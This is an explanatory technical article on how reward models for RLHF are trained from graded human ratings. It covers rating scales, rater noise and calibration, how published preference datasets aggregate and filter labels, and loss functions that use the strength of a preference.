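# Learning a reward signal from graded human ratings: scales, rater noise and aggregation

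## What graded human ratings are and how a model learns from them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert (2026) describes three steps in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The developer first trains a language model to follow requests. People then judge samples of its responses, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments by giving each response a numerical score. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

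Raters, often paid crowdworkers, judge a model's responses. Some developers ask them only which of two responses is better. Many also ask for a grade, such as 4 out of 5 or "slightly better". *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) lists AI training projects whose scales had from 3 to 19 points. But the same rater may grade the same response differently next week, and two raters may mean different things by a 4.

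### One item from start to finish

The prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" comes from MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 response pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two responses to it as an example of a pair that divides raters. Response A discusses factors to consider, starting with style, in 356 words. Response B says in 53 words that the choice comes down to personal preference.

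A developer can put this item to a rater in two ways. The rater can grade each response separately, say from 1 to 5. Each grade is an ordinal rating, which means the categories are ordered but the spacing between them is unknown. A 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but the two steps may differ in size. Averaging the grades assumes that the steps are equal. The rater can instead make a graded comparison, which means seeing both responses and saying which is better and by how much, for instance "A slightly better" or "B much better". How much better is called the preference strength, which *ResponseRank* (2025) defines as the size of the difference in utility, or value to the person, between the two responses.

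People in this field use "Likert scale" for both formats, which is confusing because the term is the name for a labelled ordinal scale. A scale's granularity is the number of points it has.

The same person can give different judgments in the two formats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the preference reversals that the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971, in which people chose A over B directly, then put a higher number on B. Those experiments used gambles, so they don't show how often reversals happen with chatbot answers, but they are a reason not to treat the gap between two separate grades as a graded comparison.

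Suppose five raters grade both necklace responses from 1 to 5. Response A gets 4, 2, 4, 5 and 2, an average of 3.4. Response B gets 3, 1, 3, 1 and 4, an average of 2.4. Four of the five raters put A ahead, so the developer records "A preferred" and often discards the rest. Lambert notes that some early projects collected comparisons on an eight-point scale but trained their reward models only on which response was preferred.

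### From labels to scores

A typical reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into one number. Call the number r1 for response A and r2 for response B. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard assumption about how these numbers relate to choices, is that the chance of preferring A rises with the difference between them along a logistic curve:

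P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training tries to minimize the loss −log sigmoid(r1 − r2), where r1 is always the reward for the response that the raters preferred.

Suppose a half-trained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 0.69. The raters did prefer A, so the loss is 0.37; if they had preferred B, it would have been 1.17. Training now raises A's score and lowers B's, in proportion to the probability the model still gives to B, 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. By the time the difference reaches 3, the predicted chance is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05, so this pair has little further effect on training. Adding 100 to both scores would change none of this, because the prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning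 by itself.

The Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strongly raters prefer a response. If the developer feeds in all five votes separately, four for A and one for B, the loss on this pair is smallest when the predicted chance that A is preferred is 0.8, which is a score difference of log 4, or about 1.39. If the developer feeds in only "A preferred", a bigger difference always lowers the loss, and the scores are held back by the influence of other pairs and the usual practice of passing over the data only once. In both cases, the loss is the same whether the four raters found A slightly better or much better. The score difference reflects how often people choose a response, which tracks how strongly they prefer it only if stronger preferences also lead to more frequent choices. Developers who want the loss to include strength have usually added a margin or a scaling factor, which *Beyond Binary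 Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls ad hoc.

The usual test of a reward model is its pair accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it scores the human-preferred response higher. The reward model is then used to train the language model. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No rater needs to look at these responses. If the reward model has learned from pairs like the necklace one to score longer answers higher, the language model's answers get longer.

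### Why raters differ

The developer could ask the five raters to grade the same two responses again a week later, and also look at how they grade everything else.

| Rater | Grades for A and B | A week later | Grades on other items | What sets this rater apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 | Mostly 2 to 4 | Nothing; the yardstick for the others |
| Ben | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | Mostly 1 and 2 | Miscalibration: harsh |
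| Chloe | 4 and 3 | 3 and 4 | Mostly 2 to 4 | Rater noise |
| Dev | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 | Nearly all 1 or 5 | Miscalibration: extreme |
| Eva | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 | Mostly 2 to 4, higher for short answers | A different opinion |

Chloe's grades show rater noise, the part of a grade that can change when the same person rates the same item again. Her change of mind alone reduces the average gap between A and B from 1.0 to 0.6.

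Ben and Dev are miscalibrated, meaning that each consistently uses the scale differently from other people. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) models each rater with an unknown function that turns an item's true value into a reported score. The function can take almost any form as long as better items get higher scores. The damage is clearest when different people grade different responses. If Ben grades only A and Ana grades only B, A gets 2 and B gets 3, although both raters prefer A.

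Having each rater grade both responses corrects for Ben, whose one-point gap is the same as Ana's, but not for Dev, whose gap is four points. Excluding Dev lowers the average gap from 1.0 to 0.25.

We can also picture each rater as having a private, continuous sense of quality, with thresholds where one grade changes to the next. Ben's thresholds are all high, while Dev's are so close together that hardly anything gets a 2, 3 or 4. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) use a statistical model of ordinal ratings with one term for each rater's severity and others for the thresholds between categories. An estimate of Ben's severity from three or four grades is unreliable, so statisticians often apply shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimate towards the average of all raters, and does so more strongly when that rater has few ratings.

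*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the phrase "human label variation" only for plausible differences, such as Eva's preference for short answers, and not for errors such as slips of attention. Such differences seem to be common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in over 30% of the examples across two datasets, and attributed more than three quarters of the disagreements to things like length, complexity or a vague prompt. The second figure depends on the researchers' own reading of sampled examples, and a plausible reason for a disagreement doesn't prove that the same raters would disagree in the same way again.

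Some writers use "noise" for all of this. *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes occasion noise (the same judge on a different day), level noise (a tough judge against a lenient one) and pattern noise (judges with different values and tastes). Calling all three noise makes sense for criminal sentencing, one of the book's main examples, because the punishment shouldn't depend on which judge the defendant gets. It makes much less sense for necklace advice, where Eva isn't wrong about anything.

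### What more raters can and cannot fix

The obvious remedy for noisy grades is to hire more raters. We can write each grade as the sum of the response's quality, how the rater tends to use the scale, the rater's personal opinion, and any momentary slip.

Averaging reduces the error from slips. If a typical slip is one point, slips throw off the average of five raters by about 0.45 points and the average of a hundred by 0.1.

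As more raters are added, their habits settle at the average habit of the pool, not at zero. One Ben matters less among a hundred raters, but if the guidelines tell everyone to save 5 for perfection, all hundred will be stingy. Agreement statistics won't catch this. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out that raters can agree with one another while all misreading the concept in the same way. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount a study of television violence whose designers pursued agreement so hard that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as an action crime show.

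Averaging more ratings doesn't remove differences of opinion either. If 70% of people would give response A a 4 and 30% would give it a 2, the average approaches 3.4, a grade no one gave. Extra raters only make the estimate of the 70–30 split more precise.

A developer who has only anonymous votes can't tell why they split, as *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves for two-way choices. A 50–50 split looks the same whether every rater is unsure and guessing, half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or everyone finds the responses equal and picks at random because the form has no "tie" button.

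Adding a tie button lets raters report that they have no preference, and asking the same raters twice helps show whether their preferences are firm. Raters who choose at random contradict themselves half the time, while raters with a firm preference never do. To measure this, score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and take each rater's long-run average score. The rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which one rater contradicts an earlier answer, equals half the variance of those averages. This difference is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences, and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for raters who choose at random. The result assumes that raters answer afresh the second time. Raters who repeat an answer from memory will seem to have firmer preferences than they do.

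Repeated ratings still don't separate a rater's habits from their opinions. Ben, Dev and Eva all repeat their own grades exactly, so we need their grades on other items to tell them apart. Even those grades may not be enough. Ghafouri and colleagues describe raters who each read "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive, and both are perfectly consistent even though they are judging different qualities.

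### Two targets for aggregation

Aggregation means combining several raters' grades into something a model can train on, and a developer can aim it at two different things.

One possible aim is to recover a single correct label. This suits questions like how many times a name appears in a document, where Kraus and Kroll expect any disagreement to be a mistake. Majority voting or a more sophisticated method is then used to correct the mistakes, and people who build evaluations call the result a gold label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that many items have no such label, because the criteria are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle.

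The other target is the population distribution, the share of the whole population that would choose each point on the scale. Kagrecha and colleagues illustrate it with an abortion policy and a traffic policy that each get 60% approval on a yes-or-no question. On a finer scale, the abortion answers might cluster at the two ends and the traffic answers near the middle, a difference that a single "approve" label can't show.

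A measure of spread may not show whether raters took opposing sides, which is one reason *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes a separate index of opposition. Ratings split evenly between 2 and 4 have the same variance as ratings split evenly between 3 and 5, but only the first split puts raters on opposite sides of the midpoint.

When raters disagree, the choice of training target determines which preferences the language model learns. Training on a single majority label treats the minority's preference as an error. Zhang and colleagues found this effect in trained reward models, which gave divisive pairs score differences similar to those for pairs that raters agreed on. In MultiPref, training on every individual vote lowered the average predicted preference from 0.79 to 0.67 on high-agreement pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on agreed ties. The models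 still failed to distinguish the divisive pairs, although the arithmetic above suggests that this training should have helped.

Aiming for the full distribution of ratings on every prompt would also be a mistake. If 30% of raters miss an arithmetic error, their ratings are wrong, and the model shouldn't learn to reproduce them. Most real prompts fall somewhere between questions with a correct answer and matters of taste. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) concede in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that where people judge by taste, a true reward function may not exist.

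### Does a finer scale help?

A finer scale can carry more information, but people may use it less reliably and less uniformly. The main question about graded ratings is which effect is larger, and the answer could well depend on the task, the raters and the target.

A scale with more points can separate mild approval from passionate approval, which, as the two policies show, a yes-or-no question can't do. But more points also mean more thresholds between ratings. A two-point scale has one and a five-point scale has four, and a rater can cross any of them by accident or place it differently from other raters.

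There is some evidence for this worry. Sachdeva and Boudol use a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hatefulness on ten items, nine of them with five answer options. The collection's creators cut the item on genocide to two options after finding that the thresholds between the five did not work properly for human raters. In the recoded version that Sachdeva and Boudol use for human ratings, only the items on sentiment and respect keep all five options. On most of the five-point items, then, raters had more points than they could use consistently. However, this evidence comes from rating comments for hatefulness rather than rating chatbot answers, and from merging options afterwards rather than offering fewer to begin with.

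## How published datasets collect graded ratings and what they discard

AI companies publish little about how they collect ratings. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert writes that he knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the collection method. The best-documented protocols come from a few research papers, some several years old, and companies may now collect ratings quite differently.

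### Comparisons with a strength attached

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. Raters first wrote down what they took each of two summaries to mean without seeing the post, then used a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one was better. Confidence differs from preference strength, because a rater can be certain that one summary is slightly better. The raters came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and had to pass a paid training stage. Usually only one rater judged each pair, because the researchers wanted to label as many pairs as possible. When several raters judged the same pair, any two of them agreed 72% of the time.

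For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic asked raters to chat with a model. At each turn, the rater saw two responses and clicked one of a row of buttons (eight, by Lambert's count) ranging from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. No button meant a tie, and raters who found the responses equally good or bad were told to click near the middle. The weakest grade therefore covers both a slight preference and no preference.

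Most of these raters were US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers picked regular workers mainly for the quality of their conversations, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. The person who wrote the prompts also judged the responses, so each pair normally had one rater. Raters and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of pairs.

Meta's protocols have four grades of strength in each direction. For *Llama 2* (2023), the options were "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Like Anthropic's middle buttons, the last option combines two different judgments, "these are nearly equal" and "I can't tell". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar scale whose lowest grade is "marginally better". MultiPref, by contrast, lets raters call a tie.

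### Ratings of one response at a time

NVIDIA has released two datasets in which raters grade each response separately. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 people in the US graded responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with one rater per response.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the scale in *HelpSteer2* but changed most of the rating procedure. They hired about 1,000 US-based raters through the labelling company Scale AI and had at least three of them grade each response. If the helpfulness grades differed by more than two points, two more raters graded the response, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per response. Each rater graded both responses to a prompt one after the other. The researchers had found that this produced better-calibrated grades, because a rater who thinks one response is much better than the other can make sure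 the two grades reflect it.

The same raters compared the two responses directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later released those judgments. A successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), covers a wider range of tasks and languages. Lambert counts both among the largest human preference datasets released recently.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used a much finer scale than five points. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific and let them talk to chatbots about anything, but nudged them towards values and controversial topics. Participants rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. They received no guidelines on what makes a response good. *PRISM-X*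 (2026), a follow-up on personalised training, still relies on these ratings because few other datasets link judgments to a detailed profile of the person who made them.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings of how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers set 0 as a question about today's weather in Seattle and 100 as a request for help with trafficking children, and participants placed everything else in between according to their own values. All 100 participants rated all 150 prompts, which is rare and makes it possible to compare how different people use the scale. However, participants rated requests rather than responses, so nobody could train an ordinary reward model directly on the ratings. The researchers also chose mostly borderline prompts, so the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to everyday chatbot use.

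Kagrecha and colleagues collected their own dataset because they needed many raters per item and a fine rating scale, and found that the popular preference datasets lacked one or the other. Their dataset has 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics at family gatherings, with answers from −5 to +5.

| Dataset | Type of judgment | Points | Ties | Raters per item | Who the raters were |
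|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Comparison, by confidence | 9 | Yes | Usually 1 | Freelancers and labelling-company workers |
| Bai and colleagues | Graded comparison | 8 | No, middle buttons instead | Normally 1 | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers |
| *Llama 2* | Graded comparison | 4 in each direction | Lowest grade includes "unsure" | – | – |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Graded comparison | 4 in each direction | Lowest grade is "marginally better" | – | – |
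| *HelpSteer* | Rating of a response | 5 | Equal grades possible | 1 | About 200 people in the US |
| *HelpSteer2* | Rating of a response | 5 | Equal grades possible | 3 to 5 | About 1,000 people in the US |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference* | Graded comparison | 6, plus "neither is valid" | No | 3 to 5 | Raters hired through Scale AI |
| *PRISM* | Rating of a response | 1 to 100, hidden | Equal scores possible | 1 | 1,500 Prolific participants, born in 75 countries |
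| *PluriHarms* | Rating of a prompt | 0 to 100 | Equal scores possible | 100 | Prolific participants |
| Kagrecha and colleagues | Answer to an attitude question | 11 | Neutral midpoint | 39 | Crowdworkers in Thailand |

The table shows a trade-off between the number of raters per item and the number of items. Projects that wanted a lot of training data mostly paid for one rating per item, which can't show whether a second rater would have agreed. The two datasets with dozens of raters per item are small and don't contain ratings of chatbot responses.

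### HelpSteer2-Preference, step by step

A dataset's raw ratings can go through a lot of processing before anyone trains on them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* is the best example because it documents every step.

A rater sees a prompt and two responses, grades each response on the five qualities, and then picks one of seven options. Six are grades of preference, which the researchers code as −3 (Response 1 is much better), −2 (better), −1 (slightly better), 1 (Response 2 is slightly better), 2 (better) and 3 (much better). The seventh, "neither response is valid", is for pairs so bad that picking a winner is pointless, and the researchers exclude those answers. The scale has no zero because Wang and colleagues left out a tie option, to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences.

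The guidelines define the grades partly by the kind of difference between the responses. "Slightly better" applies when both responses are equally correct and follow instructions equally well, and the difference is minor or a matter of taste. "Much better" applies when one answer is correct and the other isn't. If everything else is equal, the rater should prefer the shorter response.

The researchers then turn three to five answers into one label:

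1. They keep the three answers that are closest together.
2. They drop the pair if those three answers span more than two points.
3. They average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
4. They drop the pair if the result is 0.

The first two rows below are Wang and colleagues' examples. The third is a hypothetical case in which the five necklace raters answer in this format, with the long Response A as Response 1. The fourth shows a closer split.

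| Answers | Three kept | Spread | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | 4 | – | Dropped, spread too large |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −0.33, rounds to 0 | Dropped, no clear preference |
| −3 (Dev), −1 (Ana), −1 (Ben), −1 (Chloe), 2 (Eva) | −1, −1, −1 | 0 | −1 | Kept: Response 1 slightly better |
| −3, −2, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Kept: Response 2 better |

The second case is a bit odd. Two of the three raters preferred Response 1, so a majority vote would have produced a label. The protocol forbids ties, but averaging creates them, and the researchers then discard them.

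The necklace case shows a different problem, which is that a rating can be close to the others without being reliable. The procedure keeps Chloe's answer, which is noise, because it happened to land near the others this week. It discards Eva's, which reflects a stable preference for short answers. In the last row, two of five raters preferred Response 1, one of them strongly, but the final label doesn't record their preferences.

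Together, the two filters remove every pair whose three kept answers point in different directions. Such answers have a spread of at least two, from −1 to 1. Any larger spread fails the second step. If the spread is exactly two, all three answers are −1 or 1, so their average is 1/3 or −1/3 and the pair fails the fourth step.

The spread rule removes 10% of the pairs. Another 22% have an overall preference of 0 and are also dropped. That leaves 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and the rest for validation.

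The same people graded the responses and compared them. When two responses ended up with the same helpfulness grade, the combined comparison still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases, so the five-point scale was too coarse to capture many of the differences that raters would act on. Some of those preferences may be trivial, though, because raters were told to pick the shorter response when all else was equal.

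### What the agreement figures mean

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters' answers to the same item) / (average squared gap if answers were matched at random)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the gaps between ratings are squared, a 0 against a 4 on a 0-to-4 scale counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1. This measure suits ordinal ratings better than a plain agreement rate, which counts both disagreements equally, but it assumes that the steps on the scale are equal in size.

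| Stage | Weighted kappa | Disagreement, as a share of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 0.489 | 51% |
| Three closest answers kept, large spreads dropped | 0.843 | 16% |
| Overall preferences of 0 dropped | 0.878 | 12% |

Agreement had to rise from the first row of this table to the last because the researchers removed the answers and the pairs on which people disagreed. No rater changed an answer, so the increase doesn't show that raters got better at their job.

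Suppose two raters judge six pairs of responses, rating each pair either −2 or 2. They both give −2 to two pairs and 2 to another two, and they disagree on the remaining two, once in each direction. Their kappa is 0.33. Deleting the two disputed pairs raises it to 1 without any change in the raters.

The final kappa of 0.878 is also weak evidence that raters agree on strength, because the filters guarantee that the three kept answers point the same way. Suppose the raters agreed on direction, with both directions equally common, but each chose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" at random with equal probability. The average squared gap between two raters on the same item would be 4/3, against 28/3 for answers matched at random, so kappa would be 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. (It would be 0.77 if the jump from −1 to 1 counted as one step instead of two.) Real raters surely agree on strength more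 than this, but the researchers had already picked the closest answers, which raises kappa.

The ratings in *HelpSteer2* went through a similar process. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Some of the first increase may be real, because the researchers clarified their guidelines, for example on how to judge helpfulness when a prompt is unclear. But over the same period they kept only the three closest grades and removed raters who often disagreed with others, and the published figures don't separate these effects. By the end, the researchers and Scale AI had excluded about half of the annotations.

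Kappa also depends on how much the items differ. Kappa for coherence was low, rising from 0.169 to only 0.428, but the average coherence grade was 3.64 out of 4. When nearly every response gets a 3 or a 4, ratings paired at random also differ little, so even careful raters will struggle to agree much more closely than chance.

### From many grades to two labels

Even after this filtering, *HelpSteer2-Preference* still records strength, on a scale from 1 to 3. Other developers have discarded it altogether.

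Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest grade and treated the rest as binary and equally important. This reduced six of the eight buttons to two labels, so a click on the outermost button counted the same as a click two places further in. The two middle buttons, which marked the weakest grade, were also used for ties, so the ties were dropped as well.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's raters could give eight answers, four grades of preference in each direction. The developers trained on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs with similar responses. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, read this as meaning that the top two grades were merged and everything from "slightly better" down was discarded. They point out that these are separate losses. Dropping the weak grades loses samples the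 developer has already paid for, while merging the strong ones loses information about the samples that remain.

The earlier *Llama 2* paper built the grades into its loss function, so Meta has not moved steadily towards using more detail.

Convenience is one reason for collapsing grades. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers often reduce rankings to a chosen and a rejected response because this makes the data easy to optimise on.

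A better reason is that weak preferences may be mostly noise. Wang and colleagues excluded pairs with an average near zero because they thought such low-confidence preferences could confuse the reward model. This is plausible for a pair rated −1, −1, 1, where one more rater could easily have changed the result. It is less convincing for pairs with a large spread, because those raters may have held strong and opposite views. The *HelpSteer2* team acknowledged that disagreement can come from individual preferences as well as from misunderstanding the task, and chose its cut-off as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

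Some evidence suggests that weak labels are worth keeping. Stiennon and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each rater, above which they expected the rater to agree with the researchers 80% of the time. A single threshold would have assumed that all raters use the nine-point scale the same way. They used these thresholds to clean the data for choosing between reward models, but filtering the training data the same way made results worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still better than no labels. Removing the raters with the poorest agreement didn't help either.

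That result comes from one summarisation project with mostly one label per pair, and it may not carry over to datasets where several raters judge every item. Still, it comes from a direct test of the practice and counts against it.

Filtering out raters who often disagree with others could also leave a developer with raters who ask easy questions. When Bai and colleagues asked raters to review one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores, because the choice between responses was harder. Bai and colleagues decided not to filter by agreement.

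Kirk and colleagues argue for collecting fine grades even if the first model won't use them, because a developer can convert ratings into rankings later but can't recover ratings from rankings. They also wanted to let people express how strongly they felt. They acknowledge that a slider demands more thought than a choice between two responses, which adds noise to each person's answers, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

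## Loss functions that use the strength of a preference

The Bradley-Terry loss accepts only a winner and a loser, so a developer who wants to train on the grades has to modify or replace it. Some developers have added a term to the loss, and some researchers have replaced it with an older statistical model of ordered answers. In the formulas below, d is the reward model's score for response A minus its score for response B. The plain Bradley-Terry loss on a pair where the rater preferred A is −log sigmoid(d).

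### Regression on scores

If raters graded each response separately, the developer can ignore comparisons and train the model to predict the grade:

loss = (predicted score − human grade)²

Wang and colleagues train one such model on all five *HelpSteer2* qualities and another on helpfulness alone. The average grade minimises the squared error, so on the necklace question the model should learn 3.4 for response A and 2.4 for response B. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, such a score has a meaning by itself.

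One drawback of squared error is that it treats the steps between grades as equal. It also penalises errors that don't change which response scores higher. If the model gives the necklace responses 3.0 and 2.0, the gap is right, but each score still has a loss of 0.16. A harsh rater like Ben also shifts the targets.

Wang and colleagues got comparatively poor Bradley-Terry models when they turned these ratings into comparisons by subtracting one grade from the other. They suspect that people judge differently when they rate responses individually. The two kinds of data can still be used together. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple's 2024 report on its own models, describes a comparison loss that uses grades of single responses as regularization, an extra term that restrains what the model learns. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) keeps that design.

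### Margins and weights

The developers of *Llama 2* wanted the reward model to put more distance between responses that raters found more different, so they subtracted a margin m that depends on the grade:

margin loss = −log sigmoid(d − m)

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" tests margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and a milder set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With a margin of 3, the preferred response must score three units higher than the other to bring the loss down to what the plain loss would be for two equal scores.

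This assumes the developer knows how many units of reward each grade is worth. It also breaks the link between scores and how often people choose a response. Suppose four raters call A much better and one calls B much better. The plain loss is lowest at a reward difference of 1.39, as before. With a margin of 3, the loss is lowest at 4.10, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means 98% of people would choose A, instead of 80%.

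The *Llama 2* paper reports a related side effect. The margin slightly improved accuracy on pairs whose responses clearly differed, but it also pushed scores towards two extremes, and larger margins pushed them further. The paper warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the reward distribution.

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues moved the number outside the logarithm:

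scaled loss = −m × log sigmoid(d)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Training on a "much better" pair is like showing the model the same pair three times, because the update is three times as large as it would be with m = 1. The loss doesn't set a minimum gap between the scores.

The scaled loss doesn't set a larger target for stronger preferences either. Whether everyone calls A slightly better or much better, the loss keeps falling as d grows. Training increases d faster when they call A much better, which matters when training stops after one or a few passes over the data.

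When raters disagree, the weights act as extra votes. In the graded comparison of the necklace responses, Dev called A much better, Ana, Ben and Chloe called it slightly better, and Eva called B better. If the developer trains on all five answers, A has a weight of 6 and B has a weight of 2, so the loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by log 3, or 1.10. With unweighted votes, the difference would be 1.39. Half of A's weight comes from Dev, who uses the ends of every scale.

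### Soft labels

A soft label replaces "A won" with a probability p that A is better:

soft-label loss = −p × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−d)

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values of p for four grades of preference. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(d) equals p, so the target values of the score difference d are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. If the difference exceeds its target, the loss pulls the scores back together, which the margin and scaled losses never do on a pair where all the votes agree. The loss also handles ties, with a p of 0.5 and a target difference of 0.

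Apple's developers used a soft-label loss in 2024 and found that it worked better than the *Llama 2* margin. They had reason to distrust hard labels, because one grader's choice often doesn't predict another's. In the 2025 report, human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of a sample of Apple's preference data.

Using a soft label to represent the strength of a preference treats strength and agreement as the same thing, which is questionable. If two answers are identical except for a typo in one, nearly everyone would prefer the clean answer but call it only slightly better. A soft label of 0.75 would then train the model as though a quarter of people preferred the answer with the typo.

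Liu and colleagues suggest solving this in the guidelines, by telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would think the response is better. The grade would then mean what the loss assumes. But raters would be predicting other people's choices instead of reporting their own preferences, and nobody would record how much better the response is.

### Ties as a zone between two thresholds

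Bradley-Terry has no place for a tie. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper proposed a fix, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, apply to language models. Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences and will call a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold, α. As *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) writes it, A wins if the perceived difference is above α and B wins if it is below −α:

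P(A wins) = sigmoid(d − α)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, about 1.10, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, A wins with probability 0.475, the rater calls a tie with probability 0.415, and B wins with probability 0.109. The loss for a pair with a winner equals a margin loss with margin α. Training on a tied pair pulls the two scores together.

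Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that a plain Bradley-Terry model underestimates preference strength when a form has no tie button and raters who perceive a tie pick a response at random. In the example, the formulas imply that A would get half of the ties and win 68.3% of the time, so the model would learn a difference of 0.77 instead of 1. The paper's correction works like a margin that changes with the current score difference.

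Discarding the ties has the opposite effect. A wins 81% of the remaining comparisons, and the model learns a difference of 1.47. But this effect depends on how raters decide to call a tie. Chen and colleagues also test a model that Davidson proposed in 1970, in which the odds of A beating B stay at e^d however many ties there are. If raters behave this way, a developer can discard ties without distorting the other scores.

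### From two thresholds to six

Afsharrad and colleagues extend the idea of thresholds to a full scale of grades, using the ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered categories. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The rater perceives a difference u = d + e, where e is a random error. The chance that e is below any number x is sigmoid(x).
2. Thresholds cut the line of possible differences into intervals, one for each grade. The rater reports the grade whose interval contains u.
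3. The chance that u falls below a threshold t is the chance that e is below t − d, which is sigmoid(t − d).
4. The chance of a grade whose interval runs from a to b is therefore sigmoid(b − d) − sigmoid(a − d).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that step 4 assigns to the rater's grade. With a single threshold at 0, u is above the threshold with probability sigmoid(d), so the Bradley-Terry model is the two-grade case. Rao and Kupper's model is the three-grade case.

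Suppose there are seven grades, with thresholds at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. "A slightly better" covers the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. At a difference of 1, its probability is sigmoid(0.5) − sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.622 − 0.378 = 0.245.

| Grade | Interval | Probability when d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| B much better | Below −2.5 | 0.029 |
| B better | −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.047 |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.107 |
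| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.245 |
| A better | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.195 |
| A much better | Above 2.5 | 0.182 |

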